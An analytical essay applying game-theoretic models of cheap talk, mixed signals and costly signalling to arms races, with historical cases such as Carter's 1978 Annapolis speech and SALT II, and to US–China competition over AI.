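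Baliga and Sjöström prove that governments cannot avert an arms race simply by having tough ones send a hawkish message and peaceful ones a dovish message. A hawkish message would alarm the rival, so tough governments would rather sound dovish, unless a dovish message did not prevent a race either. Under the multiplier condition, a race remains certain even with these messages.

The solution divides governments into three groups by their cost of arming. The very tough have the lowest costs and include all those that would arm whatever the rival does. The fairly tough have slightly higher costs and prefer to match the rival. Ordinary governments have the highest costs and arm only if they are nearly sure the rival will.

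Both sides first send a message at the same time. Very tough and ordinary governments send the dovish message, and fairly tough ones send the hawkish message. Then both sides act:

| | Rival is very tough (dovish message) | Rival is fairly tough (hawkish message) | Rival is ordinary (dovish message) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (dovish message) | Both arm | Both arm | Only the very tough side arms |
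| Fairly tough (hawkish message) | Both arm | Neither arms | Both arm |
| Ordinary (dovish message) | Only the rival arms | Both arm | Neither arms |

No government gains by switching messages:

- An ordinary government that sounded hawkish would end up in more arms races, because most rivals are ordinary and would arm in response.
- A very tough government wants to catch its rival unarmed, and the dovish message gives it the best chance.
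- A fairly tough government cares most about knowing what the rival will do. After a hawkish message it always knows. If the rival was hawkish too, neither arms, and if the rival was dovish, both do.

A friendly message therefore never shows whether the speaker is among the most peaceful governments or the most dangerous, but it helps by ruling out the fairly tough ones. In the spiral, fear spreads from the very tough governments to those with slightly higher costs of arming, and from those to the next. Ruling out the fairly tough stops fear from spreading further, so ordinary governments can take the risk of trusting a dovish rival.

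Baliga and Sjöström match the strategies to historical cases. They treat Hitler as an insincere dove, because in 1935 he accepted a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British fleet and did not intend to respect it. They see the 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as possibly the work of two sincere doves. These examples illustrate the strategies but do not test the model, because Baliga and Sjöström assigned the labels knowing the outcome of each case.

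Two conditions fix the boundaries between the groups. Let v be the share of governments that are very tough, f the share that are fairly tough and n the share that are ordinary. At the lower boundary, a government must be indifferent between sounding hawkish, which saves it the cost of arming when it meets another fairly tough rival, and sounding dovish and then arming, which gains it μ when it meets an ordinary one:

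f × (lower boundary) = n × μ

At the upper boundary, a government must be indifferent between sounding hawkish and sounding dovish sincerely, which risks the loss d if the rival is very tough:

(1 − 2f) × (upper boundary) = v × d

This table shows the effect of talk, found by solving these conditions with d at 11 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 10. Without talk, a race would be certain in every row.

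| μ | Governments that would arm regardless | Chance that neither side arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01% | 93% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | 10% | No equilibrium of this kind |

The theorem guarantees near-certain peace only as μ approaches zero, and in this example the benefit shrinks quickly as μ grows. Even when μ is 0.01, there is a 15 percent chance that an ordinary government holds back while a very tough one arms. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of free talk can remove this danger, because governments determined to arm will never reveal it.

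The result also depends on the two sides agreeing on what the messages mean. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores them. In a third, nearly half of all governments send the hawkish message, and peace holds only about half the time even when μ is close to zero. Washington and Beijing have no settled agreement on what such messages mean, and they do not even use the same name for the technology.

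In this equilibrium, no speaker sends both messages at once. Baliga and Sjöström specify that both sides arm after any message other than the two expected ones. They include this rule to complete the equilibrium, and it is not a finding about how governments react to contradictory statements.

### How one remark can push either way

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is a simpler way to analyse a mixed remark. The examples here hold the rival's behaviour fixed and assume how often each kind of rival would make the remark. They use the conflict game with μ = 1, where a government arms if p is above (c − μ)/(d − μ).

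| | Calm listener | Frightened listener |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from being the only side unarmed, d | 6 | 9 |
| Listener's cost of arming, c | 3 | 4 |
| Value of p above which the listener arms | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| p before the remark | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Rivals planning to arm who would make the remark | 60% | 20% |
| Rivals planning to hold back who would make it | 20% | 60% |
| p after the remark | 0.43 | 0.25 |
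| Listener's choice | Changes from holding back to arming | Changes from arming to holding back |

For the calm listener, the chance that the rival plans to arm and makes the remark is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The chance that it plans to hold back and makes the remark is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Dividing 0.12 by the total of 0.28 gives a 0.43 chance that a rival who makes the remark plans to arm. For the frightened listener, the two chances are 0.10 and 0.30, which gives 0.25.

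The two columns could describe how two governments interpret the same statement, because they have different beliefs about who tends to make it. Suppose a leader says that his country will win the AI race and wants talks on AI accidents. One government may think that countries planning to race often offer talks as cover, while another may think that such countries rarely offer talks at all.

A remark does not change p if both kinds of rival are equally likely to make it, however warm or threatening it sounds. Much of what American and Chinese officials said in 2025 and 2026 may be of this kind. Almost any American administration would say that its laboratories should stay ahead and that humans should control weapons, so Beijing probably learned little from Bessent's interview in November about which kind of administration it faced.

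Bad news does not always lead to arming, either. If μ is 6, d is 1 and the listener's cost is 4, the two sides' aggressive acts are strategic substitutes, and the listener's gain from arming is 2 − 5p. When p rises from 0.20 to 0.43, as it did for the calm listener, the gain falls from 1 to about −0.14, so a listener who would have armed no longer does.

Real rivals adjust their behaviour to each other. If a remark frightens the listener into arming, a speaker who expects this has more reason to arm too, so the calm listener's estimate of 0.43 is too low. Governments that plan to arm will also start to copy any remark that soothes the listener. As they do, the remark loses its value as evidence, which brings back the original puzzle.

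### Where talk fails or does harm

Talk cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by arming whatever its rival does. If μ is 5, d is 6 and each side's cost is 3, arming is better by 2 when the rival holds back and by 3 when it arms. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that when the advantage of moving first is large, the problem becomes one of deterrence and their results on talk do not apply.

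Rivals may also be unsure which game they are playing. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, model two countries that each receive a slightly inaccurate private reading of whether attack or defence has the advantage. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if attack has the advantage and a stag hunt if defence does. A country whose reading strongly favours defence can be certain that the game is a stag hunt, and even that its rival is certain too. But at some further level of what each knows about the other's knowledge, they are no longer certain. Under the model's assumptions, this uncertainty is enough to stop both countries from ever cooperating.

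Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries talk. In the versions they examine, talk does not restore cooperation when only one country can speak and has a limited set of messages. It also fails when both countries can choose between two messages, if a country loses little enough by wrongly betraying a cooperative rival. They do not know how far these results extend.

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, governments are unsure about each other's private costs, so a message can reveal something that only the speaker knows. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, governments are unsure about a fact that affects them both. The difference matters for AI because this second kind of uncertainty includes whether superintelligence would give its owner military dominance or escape its owner's control.

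Still, the pessimistic result holds only if wrongly trusting a rival is worse than wrongly betraying one. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a government loses 1 by wrongly trusting and 8 by wrongly betraying, so the result would not apply. A government that feared domination more than an accident would consider wrongly trusting the greater loss.

Another objection is that expecting talks can encourage governments to arm, even if talks prevent wars. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, model two sides that secretly decide whether to arm and then bargain over a prize. War destroys part of the prize. A side that arms gets better terms from an unarmed rival. Apart from the price, the main drawback of arming is the risk of war with a rival that has also armed. Talks reduce that risk, which makes arming more attractive.

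Talks that let some armed rivals settle peacefully can still make war more likely, because they encourage both sides to arm. Suppose that war destroys 20 percent of the prize, that an armed side beats an unarmed one 90 percent of the time and that arming costs 16 percent of the prize. Without talks, each side has a 60 percent chance of arming. War breaks out only when both have armed, so the chance of war is 36 percent. If talks allow one in ten pairs of armed rivals to settle peacefully, each side's chance of arming rises to 67 percent and the chance of war rises to 40 percent.

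Meirowitz and colleagues prove this for arming costs that are neither too high nor too low. With these numbers, that range is narrow, from about 15 to 17 percent of the prize. They also find an exception, which is that a mediator who hears each side in private and then proposes terms can reduce both war and arming. The mediator sometimes keeps an armed side from learning that its rival is weak, and so can persuade it to accept less, which reduces the benefit of arming.

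The objection could apply to the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, if either government expected that a stronger position in AI would win it better terms and that the talks would keep the rivalry from becoming dangerous. Both were racing well before the dialogue existed, and there is no public evidence that either has sped up for this reason.

### Which game AI competition resembles

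Whether talk can help therefore depends on the payoffs of the AI race, and scholars disagree about them. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse the race to build AI that matches humans across most tasks. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit them with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma in one model. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the popular argument that one side must build the technology because the other will. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

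Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm (a low d in the conflict game) and exploiting others brings little gain (a low μ). For AI, both depend on how much a lead is worth. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up, and a state would gain less by racing while its rival held back.

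Roussel and colleagues turn these considerations into thresholds. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. The key variable is how bad a state thinks that catastrophe would be, measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these results:

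| Value of winning and uncertainty about what superintelligence requires | Both race if the catastrophe costs less than | Choice depends on what each expects | Both pause if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes most, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

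Talk about intentions can matter only in the middle range, where each state would pause if it expected the other to. Below that range, a friendly message would not stop either state from racing, and above it, neither state needs reassurance to pause.

Whether talk helps also depends on the gap in capability between the rivals. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low and the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2. Equally capable states are then in the range where talk can help. But if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, it pauses whatever the other does, and the state behind races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The leader's promises have no effect here, because the other state is racing to exploit the pause, not because it is afraid.

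These thresholds depend on strong assumptions: the states choose only once, pausing removes all risk, and both states consider a catastrophe equally bad. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race over many rounds, in which a player always does better in the current round by skipping safety. If the accumulated risk stays low, two players who both skip safety also do better overall than two who both take care. Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, two careful players do better overall, but each is still tempted to skip safety in every round. Rivals in such a race could sincerely agree on the goal and still find it hard to keep to the agreement in each round.

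In all of these models, leaders' beliefs about the danger matter as much as their intentions. A Chinese official who thought Trump meant his "hoax" remark would place him below the lower threshold, among leaders who race no matter what they hear. The warning in *Qiushi* could lead an American official to think Beijing takes the danger more seriously.

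## Why leaders speak to several audiences at once, and what rivals hear

In the models of communication between rivals, each government speaks only to the other. But a real leader's public statements also reach legislators who vote on budgets and treaties, allies who want protection, investors with money in national companies, and generals who want better weapons. Toughness pleases some of these people and frightens others. A leader with one steady aim may therefore have good reason to sound both friendly and hostile in the same speech.

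### Public and private promises

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second audience can make cheap talk more or less believable. In their model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, but the two listeners do not. Each listener chooses between two actions, and the speaker cares about both choices.

Suppose a leader is either ready to compromise on AI or determined to race, and is speaking to a rival government and to legislators at home. In each sum below, the first number is what the leader gains if the rival believes the truth instead of the opposite, and the second is what the leader gains if the legislators do. A negative number means the leader would rather deceive that listener.

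| | Leader ready to compromise | Leader determined to race | Can the rival believe a private claim? | Can both listeners believe a public claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 | No | Yes |
| Subversion | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Yes | No |
| One-sided discipline | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes | Yes |

A listener can believe what a leader says in private only if neither kind of leader would gain by deceiving that listener. When the leader speaks publicly, both listeners hear the same message, so they can believe it only if neither kind of leader would gain overall by deceiving them both.

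Under mutual discipline, the leader always wants the rival to expect compromise and the legislators to expect toughness, so neither can believe him in private. In public, a lie would gain him 1 from one listener and lose him 3 from the other, so he tells the truth. Under subversion, he would tell the rival the truth in private, but in public he denies being ready to compromise because the legislators would punish him for it. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a summit at which leaders negotiate entirely in public and produce only "vacuous posturing". Under one-sided discipline, he would mislead the legislators in private, but the rival's presence keeps him honest with them in public.

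A public promise about AI is therefore not always more informative than a private one. If American or Chinese leaders mainly fear looking weak at home, their officials may learn more from each other in private talks than from summit statements.

These results come from a very simple model. McLean's *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) allows for three kinds of speaker and finds cases in which private talk is informative but no public statement is credible. The laboratory experiment in Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes how a speaker and a listener communicate.

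*It takes two* (Levy and Razin 2004) applies a similar idea to democracies. In the model, a democratic leader wants to speak privately to the citizens, who share the leader's aims, but the other country hears everything. When aggressive acts are strategic complements, meaning that aggression by one side gives the other more reason to be aggressive, two democracies have the best chance of settling a conflict peacefully. A democracy facing a non-democracy may have no better chance than two non-democracies, so American openness alone would not necessarily make a race with China safer.

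### When an outsider speaks

Rivals also listen to people who do not decide policy. Baliga and Sjöström add such an outsider to the conflict game. He lives in country A, knows its leader's private cost of arming, and can act only by making public statements. Everyone knows what he wants. A hawkish outsider wants A to arm and its rival, B, to hold back, while a dovish one wants both to hold back.

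In the earlier example, μ is 1 and d is 6, so when there is no outsider, governments with a cost below 2 arm. A hawkish outsider provokes B only when A's leader is wavering, with a cost between about 2.2 and 4. Such a leader would hold back if left alone but will arm if B seems likely to. B understands this, expects A to arm, and arms too unless it is one of the 40 percent of governments that never do. A's leader foresees B's response and arms.

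Baliga and Sjöström's formulas give these results:

| | No outsider | Outsider stays silent | Outsider provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often this happens once there is an outsider | – | 82% | 18% |
| A arms | 20% | 26% | 100% |
| B arms | 20% | 23% | 60% |
| Neither arms | 64% | 56% | 0% |

Silence makes both sides more hawkish because it shows that A's leader is not wavering. Wavering leaders would not have armed in a game without an outsider, so once B rules them out, it has more reason to fear that A will arm. Overall, the chance that neither side arms falls from 64 to 46 percent. Even A's most hawkish leaders are worse off, because they are more likely to face an armed rival.

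A dovish outsider has no influence in this game. He would choose the most soothing words whatever he knew about A's leader, so B learns nothing from them.

When aggression makes the other side back down, only the dovish outsider has influence. Baliga and Sjöström compare his message to a peace rally and mention Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. B takes the rally as a sign that A's leader will back down, so B becomes more aggressive, and A's leader then does back down. If μ is 6 and d is 1, the outsider's presence lowers A's chance of arming from 40 to 30 percent and raises B's from 40 to 45 percent. The chance that neither arms rises only from 36 to 38 percent. A hawkish outsider has no influence because any message that made B more aggressive would make his own side less aggressive.

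A provocation harms both leaders, but they can't simply agree to ignore it, because B has learned something true about A's leader and cannot forget it. An appeal for calm from B would not settle the matter, since B would want A to stay calm whatever B itself planned to do. Aumann made the same point about promises in the stag hunt. A's leader might even suspect a trick.

Restraint can also make a leader less popular. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that President Jimmy Carter lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. They show that if reacting to a provocation raises a leader's popularity enough, and some further conditions hold, a calm response is no longer an equilibrium.

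In the AI race, the outsider might be a senator, an agency head or a company executive. Few of them know a president's real intentions as well as the model assumes. An outsider who is guessing may lead the rival to take a harder line without getting their own leader to do the same. Baliga and Sjöström find that this gamble is more likely to succeed when tension is already high.

Outsiders have even more power if the rival cannot tell them apart from the leadership. Baliga and Sjöström cite Daniel Ellsberg's account of American naval patrols that went into the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the highest officials in Washington had approved them.

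The outsider's influence depends on how the rival responds to aggression, and he loses that influence if both sides are too unsure what the response will be. Americans disagreed throughout the Cold War about whether toughness would restrain the Soviet Union or provoke it, and the disagreement divided President Carter's closest advisers.

### Carter at Annapolis

Carter hoped to conclude SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. His Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, wanted to keep the treaty separate from other quarrels with Moscow. In WGBH's *Interview with Cyrus Vance* (1987), he argued that linking arms control to the rest of foreign policy complicated negotiations and put progress at risk. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the National Security Adviser, wanted Moscow to face consequences for its conduct in Africa, where it was helping Ethiopia fight Somalia.

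In February 1978 Brzezinski argued for sending an aircraft carrier group to the Horn of Africa, and Vance opposed the move, according to minutes listed in the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*. Vance pointed out that Ethiopia had asked for help against an invasion, according to TIME's *Cy vs. Zbig*. Papers Past's *Unusual denial of ‘split’ report* says that in April a State Department spokesman denied that the administration had "serious divisions" over the Soviet Union.

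On 7 June 1978, Carter addressed the graduating class of the US Naval Academy at Annapolis, live on radio and television. In *President Carter's Speech at Graduation* (Carter, 1978), he called détente central to world peace and said that the prospects for SALT II were good and that he was convinced the Soviet people wanted peace.

About a third of the way through the speech, Carter's tone hardened. He said the Soviet Union seemed to take détente to mean "a continuing aggressive struggle for political advantage". He condemned its military buildup, its use of proxy forces and its abuse of human rights. He also told the new officers that the Navy would get the largest share of the highest defence budget in American history. He concluded that Moscow could choose confrontation or cooperation, and that the United States was ready for either.

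James Fallows, Carter's former chief speechwriter, blamed the way Carter had put the speech together. CommonWealth Beacon's *James Fallows and Jimmy Carter* relates that Fallows became a public critic of the president with a cover article in *The Atlantic* in May 1979. In that article he wrote that Carter had in effect stapled a memo from Vance to one from Brzezinski without resolving the tension between them. Vance later wrote that the speech underlined "the image of an inconsistent and uncertain government".

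But Carter's position on SALT II was more coherent than this suggests. He said at Annapolis that he did not want to link the treaty to other disputes, but that in a democracy such disputes would make agreement harder. In April he had privately told Vance that SALT would suffer unless détente became more reciprocal, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Soviet readers could take his public statement as either an honest forecast of American opinion or a veiled threat.

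### What Moscow heard

Soviet leaders were already uneasy before Annapolis. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1978) reported that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and Georgi Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on America, had replied to Carter's tougher tone in an earlier speech at Wake Forest University and to Brzezinski's comments. On 31 May the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked Vance to explain an "explosion of propaganda" against the Soviet Union, according to the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978).

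The day after Carter's Annapolis speech, Brezhnev told the Politburo that Carter's foreign policy was increasingly aggressive (*Speech by L.I. Brezhnev to CPSU CC Politburo, 08 June 1978*). He singled out Brzezinski's statements and thought Carter meant to win re-election on an anti-Soviet platform. He did not mention the Annapolis speech, so its effect on him is uncertain.

Brezhnev's planned reply was itself a mixed signal. He proposed an unsigned article for all the main Soviet newspapers that would attack Carter's policy and end by calmly confirming the Soviet commitment to détente. He wanted milder language for a joint declaration with the Warsaw Pact allies, partly because the Romanians had to approve it.

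The party newspaper *Pravda* publicly blamed Brzezinski for the trouble, according to NZPA's *‘Carter’s instability poisons atmosphere’*. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, gave a fuller analysis in a secret letter of 11 July, *Soviet-American Relations in the Contemporary Era* (Dobrynin, 1978). He wrote that Brzezinski and several domestic advisers had persuaded Carter that a harsher line would stop his decline at home. He thought it was really Carter who faced the choice between cooperation and confrontation, because he could lose the 1980 election if he wrecked the arms treaty.

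Dobrynin therefore advised Moscow to keep pursuing SALT II and to respond to Carter's positive gestures, which would strengthen the moderates around the president. But he also believed that Soviet firmness had made Washington retreat, which gave Moscow a reason to be firm again.

### From Vienna to the Senate

The negotiations continued after the speech. In a memo on priorities for 1979–80 (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*), Vance thought an agreement might be only a month or two away. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II at their Vienna summit of 15–18 June 1979, which the Reagan Library's *Study on U.S.-Soviet Summits, 1932-79* covers.

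In Vienna, Brezhnev asked what would happen to SALT if one side later revised its decisions or ignored them. The National Security Archive traces this worry to March 1977, when Vance brought new American proposals to Moscow. Brezhnev was apparently more troubled by a reversal of policy than by a speech that mixed rivalry and cooperation.

The treaty then needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Critics said it left the Soviet Union too strong and would be hard to verify. A dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the debate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November 1979, but only by nine votes to six. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

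The Annapolis speech explains little of this. Moscow signed the treaty a year after the speech, and the narrow committee vote shows that domestic opposition was already serious before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion then ended any realistic chance of approval.

Mixed signals may still have done indirect harm. On 4 December 1979 Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that Moscow feared a continuing decline in relations that could put arms control in question. He thought Soviet leaders now saw more direct intervention in Afghanistan as worth the consequences. A government that expects to lose a treaty anyway gives up less by invading. But Shulman also pointed to the turmoil in Iran, and one speech was a small part of the decline in relations.

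### Churchill's "luxury" fleet

In February 1912 two British ministers sent Germany mixed signals. Lord Haldane, the war minister, was in Berlin exploring an agreement to slow the naval race. On 9 February Winston Churchill, who headed the navy, said in Glasgow that Britain's fleet was a necessity while Germany's was more of a luxury. The word "luxury" outraged the German press.

Churchill later wrote that Haldane had found the speech helpful because he had used almost the same arguments in Berlin, though Churchill had an obvious interest in remembering it that way. In any case, the governments disagreed over substance. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Britain refused to do so in the form Germany asked for, and Germany went ahead with a larger fleet.

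### What ambiguity can achieve

Farrell and Gibbons argue formally that a leader can benefit from being unclear. Suppose that a rival will keep negotiating if there is a fair chance that the leader is ready to compromise, and that legislators will support him if there is a fair chance that he is determined to race. If everyone thinks the chances are about even, he can keep both the negotiations and the legislators' support by remaining "inscrutable". In the example of mutual discipline, either kind of leader receives a payoff of 3 by revealing nothing and 2 by telling the truth in public.

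Carter needed a coalition of this sort because he could not ratify SALT II without the votes of senators who distrusted Moscow. His tough words at Annapolis might have helped persuade them that he was not naive about the Soviet Union.

Ambiguity can also help a rival save face. A leader may have to respond to an open threat but can ignore a hint. Two governments can accept the same terms more easily if the text does not show who gave way. Washington and Beijing may have benefited from this in September 2026, when each used its own name for the technology in describing their new dialogue.

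In Farrell and Gibbons's model, ambiguity helps the speaker, but both listeners would do better if they knew the truth. Ambiguity also gets harder to maintain as an agreement nears completion, because legislators vote on a specific text and inspectors have to know what to count. It is therefore more useful for starting talks on AI than for finishing a verification agreement.

### Deliberate ambiguity or a divided government

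A rival can look for signs of whether ambiguity is deliberate or the result of a divided government. Officials who have agreed on an ambiguous position tend to repeat the same wording and give the same explanation in private. In a divided government, each faction stresses the part it likes, and policy changes depending on who last persuaded the leader. The clearest evidence comes when an agency acts against the stated policy, because a leader in control will reverse the action or publicly accept responsibility for it.

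Carter's private instructions and public words on SALT II largely agreed, which suggests that his position was deliberate. But the open rivalry between his advisers, Fallows's account and Vance's verdict all suggest that his administration was divided. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Carter took a harder line, which Bunk, a website on American history, describes as a victory for hardliners such as Brzezinski over Vance.

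Beijing could learn little about the dispute in Washington over chips from Bessent's assurance in November 2026 that all officials were following Trump's instructions, because a divided government would have said the same. Beijing would learn more if Trump overruled one side and the agencies then kept to his decision.

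## What costly actions add to contradictory words

A costly signal can help a rival decide which of a government's conflicting statements to believe. How much it helps depends on whether governments with other intentions would have sent the same signal.

### When a cost separates two kinds of state

Suppose that a state is either trustworthy, meaning that it would match a rival's restraint, or an exploiter that would take advantage of it. If the rival believes that the state is trustworthy, a trustworthy state gains bT and an exploiter gains bE. An action that costs k, whatever happens afterwards, tells the two apart only if:

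bE < k ≤ bT

With bT at 5 and bE at 3, an action that costs 4 distinguishes the trustworthy state from the exploiter, because only the trustworthy state gains by taking it. Both would take an action that costs 2, so the rival would learn nothing from it, and neither would take one that costs 6. If bE rises to 7, no action can distinguish them, because any cost high enough to deter the exploiter also deters the trustworthy state.

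An arms race can easily make bE the larger of the two. Both kinds of state want the rival to relax, but only the exploiter can then take advantage of the rival's mistake. The political scientist Andrew Kydd found that a state can get around this problem with an action that costs the exploiter more than it costs the trustworthy state.

### Building trust on small stakes

In Kydd's model, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test, two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate or defect. A trustworthy state has the payoffs of an assurance game, and an exploiter has those of a prisoner's dilemma. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, the second meeting paid these amounts in dollars:

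| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy player cooperates | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trustworthy player defects | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Exploiter cooperates | 0.67 | 0 |
| Exploiter defects | 1.00 | 0.33 |

An exploiter loses 33 cents by cooperating, whatever the rival does. A trustworthy player loses 33 cents by cooperating if the rival defects, but gains 33 cents if the rival cooperates.

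The stakes of the first meeting determine whether cooperation works as a signal. Let α be the first meeting's payoffs as a share of the second's, and let t be the probability each player assigns to the other being trustworthy. An exploiter that cooperates in the first meeting gives up α/3 for a chance t of gaining an extra 2/3 by betraying a trusting rival in the second. It therefore prefers to defect at once if α is greater than 2t.

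A trustworthy player who cooperates at first gains α/3 if the rival is also trustworthy and loses α/3 if it is not. It also has a chance t of gaining an extra 2/3 from mutual cooperation later. When t is below one half, it takes the risk if α is below 2t/(1 − 2t). First-round cooperation therefore separates the two kinds of player when α lies between the two limits:

| Chance that the rival is trustworthy | First-round stakes that separate, as a share of later stakes |
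|---|---|
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 33% | 67% to 200% |

Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a first step of the right size, however little they trust each other. But the range of workable sizes is narrow when trust is low. Two governments that could only guess how much they trusted each other might easily choose a step too small to prove anything or too large to risk, and mixed signals make guessing harder.

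Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. They paired the players at random and told each player whether they were the trustworthy kind, but gave only the probability that their partner was. The results supported Kydd's mechanism. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. But few players risked cooperating at the highest stakes, so trustworthy pairs ended up cooperating most often when the first-round stakes had been moderate.

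Even so, trustworthy pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of stakes and trust, and in 14 of them every trustworthy pair should have cooperated in the second round. The actual cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 percent across all levels of trust, and at 54 percent when trust was high. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at medium stakes.

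Some players were also too pessimistic. Among trustworthy players who should have cooperated at first, those who cooperated later guessed their partner's kind correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who defected. Experienced officials may judge better than students playing for a dollar. Still, the experiment suggests that much suspicion can remain after a well-chosen first step.

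### Four kinds of cost

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) classifies costs by when a state incurs them and by whether its later conduct changes them. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave examples of each kind for AI.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of later conduct | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
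| Sunk | Now | None | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Continuing checks on AI systems, or tools that account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

A single action often combines several kinds of costly signal. A government that opens a testing centre pays for the building up front, commits itself to running costs and may embarrass itself if it later ignores the results.

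Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened war over territory and that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
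| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the country could recover it by following through. For the other three kinds of cost, the small differences in believability between costs of 0 and 2 could be due to chance. If promises of restraint work the same way, a token sacrifice may add little to friendly words unless the government gets something back by keeping its promise. But Quek's participants were judging a threat, and people may be harder to convince that a rival will hold back.

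Governments may also send few sunk-cost signals, the simplest kind in theory. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) finds almost no clear-cut cases among the examples that international relations scholars usually give. However, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected the members' judgements of a country's resolve.

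Costly signals can contradict one another, as words can. CSET observes that messages from governments and companies can strengthen a commitment when they agree, but that officials who don't understand the technology may misread them. It also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A rival could mistake a company's commercial decision to open its models to testers for a national policy of restraint.

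### When the exploiter has the most to gain

How useful sunk costs are depends on what an exploiter could do once its rival trusted it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the extreme case in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and ask how the country could convince its adversaries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. An adversary that remained unconvinced might attack first to prevent the United States from gaining the advantage.

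In their model, state A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and sends a signal. State B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose a war lowers each side's payoff by 10, and using the advantage raises A's payoff by 50 if A is aggressive and by nothing if A is restrained.

If B believes that A is restrained, a restrained A gains 10 (bT) because it avoids the war. An aggressive A gains 60 (bE) because it avoids the war and then dominates B. Because the aggressive A gains more, no sunk cost lets B tell the two apart. A incurs installment costs however it behaves, so they fail for the same reason.

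Tying hands and reducible costs can still work, but in a different way. If A would lose at least 50 by using its advantage, even an aggressive A would hold back, and B would not need to know which kind of A it faced. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control. It could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

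But the stake would have to be worth more than domination, and offering that much might be politically impossible. An aggressive United States might also be able to take the chips back by force. Reputation is a weaker safeguard, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country profited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

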